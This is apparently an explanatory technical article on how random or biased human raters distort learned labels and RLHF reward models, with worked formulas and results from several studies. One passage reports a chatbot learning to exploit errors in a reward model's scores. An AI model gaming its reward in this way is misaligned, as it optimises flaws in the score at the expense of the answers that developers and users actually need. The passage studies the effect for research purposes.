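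After a warm-up, the method computes a replacement label for each item at every epoch, mixing 90% of the previous replacement with 10% of a value derived from the most probable bins. It compares these replacements with the original labels to estimate the errors, and caps each estimate at a limit that it adjusts to the typical size of the errors. For larger errors, it relies on order instead of exact values, training the network to represent items in neighbouring bins similarly and items in distant bins differently. It also gives less weight to items whose probabilities are spread over many bins.

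Guo and colleagues compared GRAIN with ordinary squared error and with adapted versions of other methods, including SuperLoss, which gives less weight to examples with high losses. The table shows average absolute errors. The first three rows are for age in years, and the last is for a measure of bone age from X-rays.

| Dataset and label errors | Squared error | Co-teaching | SuperLoss | GRAIN |
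|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, weakest artificial noise | 8.13 | 7.84 | 7.69 | 6.81* |
| UTKFace, strongest artificial noise | 10.25 | 8.28 | 8.23 | 7.35* |
| APPA-REAL, ages guessed by people | 10.75 | 12.67 | 12.67 | 10.22 |
| Bone-Age, real annotation errors | 13.56 | 14.39 | 13.59 | 12.85 |

\* With extra image augmentation that the other methods didn't have, so part of the advantage may come from that.

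GRAIN did best in every row, but its advantage over squared error on the two datasets with real errors was only about 5%. Co-teaching and SuperLoss helped with artificial noise, but with real errors they were no better than squared error, or clearly worse. On APPA-REAL, people's errors in guessing age depend on the face, since someone who looks old for their age looks old to most people. A low loss therefore doesn't indicate that a label is correct.

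The artificial noise was centred on the true ages, so it isn't a direct test of random annotators. GRAIN's mathematical guarantee also assumes that errors average zero for every item, and random annotators' errors don't. I expect GRAIN would still help, because its bins can pick out the most common answer, but someone would need to test this.

### Rare but correct answers

All these methods identify random labels by their disagreement with a prediction, so they can't distinguish a careless label from a correct one that nothing else in the data supports. Suppose a review looks excellent, but one careful annotator notices that it describes a different product and gives it a 2. If the two-source model predicts a 9, it gives that label practically no weight. More data won't help if the network's features don't capture the mismatch between the review and the product.

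Tracking each annotator's reliability can make this worse. Someone who mostly labels difficult items, or who notices things others miss, will often disagree with the predictions. If the estimated share of their labels that are reliable falls to 20%, even their ordinary labels count for less. For example, an 8.5 on an item predicted at 9 gets a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.92.

Nguyen and colleagues reduce the problem by letting σ vary between items, with larger values where opinions naturally differ. If the prediction is 9, a label of 6 gets a weight of 0.46 with σ = 1.5 but almost none with σ = 0.5. But random labels on items with a larger σ also keep more of their weight.

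A company can check for this by asking a trusted annotator to rate some of the items whose labels the model has discounted. In the running example with σ = 0.5, fewer than 1 in 20 labels with a weight below one half should be reliable. If the trusted annotator agrees with many more than that, the model is discarding real information.

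## What do random raters do to a reward model?

Chatbot developers can't ask a person to judge every answer their model produces during training, so they collect human ratings or choices for a sample of answers and train a network, called a reward model, to predict them. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

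Random raters push the reward model's scores too close together. When raters score answers individually, this has the same effect on the chatbot as a stronger penalty for changing it, and the developer can compensate by weakening the penalty. When raters choose between two answers, the largest score differences shrink most, and the developer has to change the loss function to recover them. If random raters are equally common for every answer, neither effect ranks a worse answer above a better one, but raters who share a mistake can reverse the ranking.

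### Shrunken ratings act like a stronger penalty

A chatbot trained only to maximise the reward model's scores can drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, λ times a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the original model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the ideal result of this training. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the trained chatbot gives that answer with probability

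$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where π_ref is the original model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A reward model trained with squared error on mixed ratings learns r = p r\* + (1 − p)m, where r\* is the true rating. The constant (1 − p)m raises every answer's weight by the same factor, so dividing by Z(x) removes it. This leaves

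$$e^{\,p\,r^*/\lambda} = e^{\,r^*/(\lambda/p)}$$

Shrunken scores with a penalty of λ therefore produce exactly the same chatbot as true scores with a penalty of λ/p. At p = 0.7, the penalty is effectively 43% stronger.

Suppose two answers deserve a 9 and a 5, the original model gives them equally often, and λ = 2. With true scores, training makes the better answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, so it appears 88% of the time. With mixed ratings, the scores are 7.8 and 5, and the better answer appears 80% of the time. Lowering the penalty λ to 1.4 would bring the rate back to 88%. A developer who chooses λ by checking the chatbot's answers might make this correction without knowing about the random raters.

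Shrinkage can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a chatbot improves slowly if the reward model gives the chatbot's initial answers nearly equal scores, no matter how accurately it ranks them. Multiplying every score by 0.7 cuts the variance roughly in half.

Some training methods cancel the shrinkage automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If every score is 0.7 times what it should be, the standard deviation is too, so the result is the same as with true scores. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this holds for any positive rescaling.

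They also studied a harder case, in which the reward for each answer flips at random. In one test on school math problems, 20% of wrong answers received the reward for a right one, and 30% of right answers didn't receive it. This is equivalent to making half the rewards random (p = 0.5), with 40% of the random ones positive. A small language model reached 74.3% accuracy with correct rewards and 65.9% with noisy ones. Correcting the noisy rewards, which includes dividing them by 0.5, raised accuracy to 70.6%.

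That test used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With standard GRPO and milder noise, the same correction made no real difference to accuracy (75.4% with it, 75.7% without). Also removing the flips' contribution to the standard deviation raised accuracy to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% for correct rewards. Undoing shrinkage may not explain all of these gains, because a second language model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with correct ones.

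None of these rescalings helps if the reliable share varies between answers, because the order of the scores can then change.

### Choices between two answers

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better instead of asking for a rating. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap d between their scores:

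$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_A - r_B$$

Raters prefer response A to response B 50% of the time if the two have equal reward, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5. The reward model is trained with cross-entropy, so for a pair with many labels it learns the reward gap that reproduces the share of raters who chose A.

Now suppose that a share 1 − p of the raters flip a coin. The share who choose A becomes

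$$q = p\,\sigma(d) + \frac{1-p}{2}$$

and the fitted gap is

$$\hat d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For a true gap of 5 with 10% random raters, q falls from 99.3% to 94.4%, which corresponds to a gap of only 2.8. Random raters choose B half the time however much better A is, so q can't exceed 95% and the fitted gap can't exceed ln 19, or 2.94.

| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% random | Fitted gap, 30% random | Fitted gap, 50% random |
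|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.49 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 1.70 | 1.08 |
| No limit | 2.94 | 1.73 | 1.10 |

Small reward gaps between answers shrink by about the factor p, as ratings do. Large gaps shrink much more, so the reward model scores a clearly better answer almost the same as an overwhelmingly better one. Weakening the drift penalty by a single factor can't correct both kinds of shrinkage.

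These figures are for pairs fitted separately, but a reward model gives each answer one score, so the gaps have to add up. Suppose A is truly 3 points better than B, and B is 3 points better than C. With 10% random raters, fitting each pair separately gives gaps of 2.28 for A against B, 2.28 for B against C, and 2.90 for A against C. No three scores can produce those gaps. If every pair gets the same number of labels, the best fit has gaps of 1.95, 1.95 and 3.89. The gap between A and C is now above the 2.94 ceiling for separately fitted pairs, but all three gaps are only 65% of their true size. How much the scores shrink therefore depends partly on which pairs the company asked about.

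It is hard to know how many random choices real datasets contain. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error finder on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the labels in three of them, but 39% and 48% in the other two. Some flagged labels may be reasonable judgements that the tool couldn't predict, so the highest figures probably reflect debatable choices as well as careless raters. Random choices are also right half the time, so they would be about twice as common as the wrong labels they cause.

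### Building coin flips into the model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for random choices in one of the first large experiments of this kind. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair. The reward model assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, so it predicted choices with

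$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" argues that people make some errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that errors practically disappear as the gap between the clips grows.

If 10% of choices really are random, this formula removes the compression. When the true gap is 5, raters choose the better clip 94.4% of the time, which is exactly what the formula predicts for that gap. The reward model can then account for the errors without shrinking the gap, and the three scores in the earlier example can fit all their pairs exactly.

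This is the two-source loss from the previous section, applied to choices. Suppose the model predicts a reward gap of 5 between two clips, and a rater chooses the one with the lower predicted reward. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, that label pushes the gap down with a gradient of magnitude 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Assuming that 10% of choices are random reduces the magnitude to 0.11, because the label is then much more likely to be random than considered.

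The correction removes the bias but can't restore the information lost to random choices. When 10% of choices are random, a label for two equally good clips gives 81% as much information about their reward gap as a label from a reliable rater. For clips with a reward gap of 5, it gives about 10% as much.

The assumed rate also has to be roughly right. If 30% of choices are random and the model assumes 10%, a true gap of 5 is estimated as 2.0, only slightly better than the 1.7 estimated with no correction. If no choices are random but the model still assumes 10%, it can't predict that raters will choose the better clip more than 95% of the time, though they may do so. Training would then keep widening the gap until something else, such as a penalty on large weights, stopped it.

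Christiano and colleagues write that early experiments had found the 10% assumption and their other changes to the basic method helpful, but their published tests, which remove parts of the method one at a time, don't remove this assumption. Those tests also used simulated choices that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, so they couldn't have shown how well the assumption handles human errors. The researchers also rescaled the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation, which would have cancelled any overall shrinkage but couldn't have restored the relative sizes of large and small reward gaps.

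A natural extension is to estimate a separate error rate for each rater. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a model in which rater k gives the label that fits the shared scores with probability q_k:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(d) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(-d)$$

The 10% assumption is the same as setting q_k to 0.95 for every rater. A rater who always flips a coin has a q_k of 0.5, which removes d from the formula, so that rater's choices don't affect the scores.

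### Giving each rater a separate scale

Careful raters can also use a scale differently, with some scoring generously and others harshly. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrected for this in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations in which people scored the answers from 0 to 100. Raj took a reward model trained on everyone's choices and fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 raters to convert the model's scores into that person's ratings.

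Some raters had given as few as six ratings, so their lines were unreliable. Raj therefore moved each line part of the way towards the average line, and further for raters with fewer ratings. Statisticians call this shrinkage too, but it is deliberate and isn't caused by random annotators.

| How the model's scores become ratings | Error on held-out ratings (root mean square) | Change |
|---|---|---|
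| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average | 23.33 | −8.6% |

One line for everyone is too low for generous raters and too high for harsh ones. Separate lines remove this bias but add variance, because each line depends on fewer ratings. Pulling the lines towards the average removes some of that variance. By this comparison, about four-fifths of the total gain comes from removing bias.

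Most of the improvement comes from knowing how generous each rater is. Adjusting only the height of the lines reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only their slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The gain from adjusting the height appeared even after Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. On a second dataset, of harmfulness ratings, either adjustment alone made the predictions worse, but both together reduced the error by 9.7%.

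This differs from the bias that random annotators cause. Raj measured how well the lines predict each person's other ratings, and a random rater's other ratings are also random. As with the crowd layer, the best line for such a rater is flat, so it contains no information about the answers.

The method also leaves the reward model unchanged, so any compression from the original training remains. The corrected scores picked the better of two answers exactly as often as the uncorrected ones, 68.3% of the time. A company could look for random raters by checking for unusually flat lines, but it would need enough ratings from each person. With about three ratings per person, the method did worse than using a single line for everyone.

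### Adding labels from another source

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A may be slightly better and most raters notice, or A may be far better but only 40% of raters read the answers and the other 60% chose at random. The choices for one pair aren't enough to tell which case is true, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.85 in both.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to separate answer quality from rater disagreement. They first confirmed that a reward model trained on the share of votes for each answer gives smaller reward gaps between answers than one trained only on the majority's choice. This is the compression described above, although their raters may have disagreed for good reasons rather than at random.

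Their alternative gives each answer an average quality and a standard deviation, which is larger when opinions differ more. Choices alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They therefore added two coarse labels, called anchors, which record whether an answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the first with 84% probability and the second with 50%. If quality follows a bell curve, the average and standard deviation must both be 1.

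Small reward models were trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several choices per pair, and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model reached 71.7% accuracy when trained on vote shares and 75.9% when trained on majority choices. Adding a standard deviation without anchors gave 73.2%, and adding anchors gave between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, lower than the 59.3% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares.

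The method aims to remove the bias that arises when disagreement compresses gaps, but it is less clear that removing this bias explains the higher accuracy. The anchors came from a separate reward model or from large language models acting as judges, so they added information that the ordinary Bradley–Terry models lacked. Giving the Bradley–Terry models the same extra labels would be a fairer comparison. I suspect the labels account for much of the gain, since estimating the standard deviation alone helped little.

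When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot, it soon learned to exploit errors in the scores from the model based on majority choices. The model based on vote shares was harder to exploit, although the two were about equally good at picking the best of several answers. We would expect this if smaller gaps act like a stronger drift penalty, but Fang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

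A company can also collect a few labels that it knows are correct. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, did this for reward models that predict whether a single answer is good or bad. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with flip rates that differed between answers. One network estimates the rates for each answer by making the corrected labels resemble the clean ones given to similar answers. A second network, the reward model, then trains with a corrected loss. If μ is the chance that a good answer gets a bad label and ν the chance of the opposite mistake, the loss for a "good" label is

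$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

where ℓ_good and ℓ_bad are the ordinary losses for the two labels. They proved that this equals the clean loss on average if the flip rates are right. For raters who flip coins, μ and ν are both (1 − p)/2, so the denominator is p. This is the earlier division by p in another form, and it likewise removes bias at the price of more variance.

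The table shows how much of the variation in clean test labels (R²) each model explained:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Corrected loss, one flip rate for all answers | Corrected loss, separate rates (CleanRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The gain probably comes mostly from removing bias, because the correction by itself tends to increase variance. Depending on the dataset, 46% to 75% of the gain required separate flip rates, because a single rate can't fully correct errors concentrated on certain answers. CleanRM had the lowest squared error of the methods tested on all three datasets, but several others had lower absolute error.

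The benefit carried over to chatbots. With CleanRM, one chatbot's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 0.67 to 0.79. The chatbot's training algorithm, GRPO, cancels uniform shrinkage, so the improvement must have come from changes in the relative scores of the answers. CleanRM hasn't yet been extended to choices between two answers, and all the label errors were simulated.

### Raters who err together

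Raters who choose by coin flip can't create a preference between two equally good answers. If reliable raters split 50–50, adding any number of coin flippers leaves the split at 50–50 and the fitted reward gap at 0. Raters who lean toward the same answer do create a gap, which is why the dispute over human feedback described earlier centered on shared errors.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label distressing material under pressure might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, a possible source of shared errors. If these raters make a fraction f of the choices, and the pressure raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50–50 split becomes 53–47, and the comforting answer gains a reward advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

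Further training can magnify a small advantage in reward. Under the formula for the ideal chatbot, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other answer by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 if λ = 0.1. Weakening the drift penalty (a lower λ) to make up for random raters would therefore also strengthen the effect of shared errors.

Hiring more people does not remove the shift of fδ. Working conditions that affect whole teams also make the labels less informative than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation increases the variance of the result without changing the average shift.

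Most of this has been argued rather than measured. Research and press reports document psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, but little direct evidence exists about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show mathematically that a shared shift survives, using illustrative values for f, δ and the correlation. They present no data showing that strain changes raters' choices, and don't claim that it affected any particular chatbot.

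A company with timestamps and rater identities could look for the effect by checking whether raters' choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, while controlling for changes in topic, instructions and the chatbot being rated. Stable choices would be evidence against the hypothesis.
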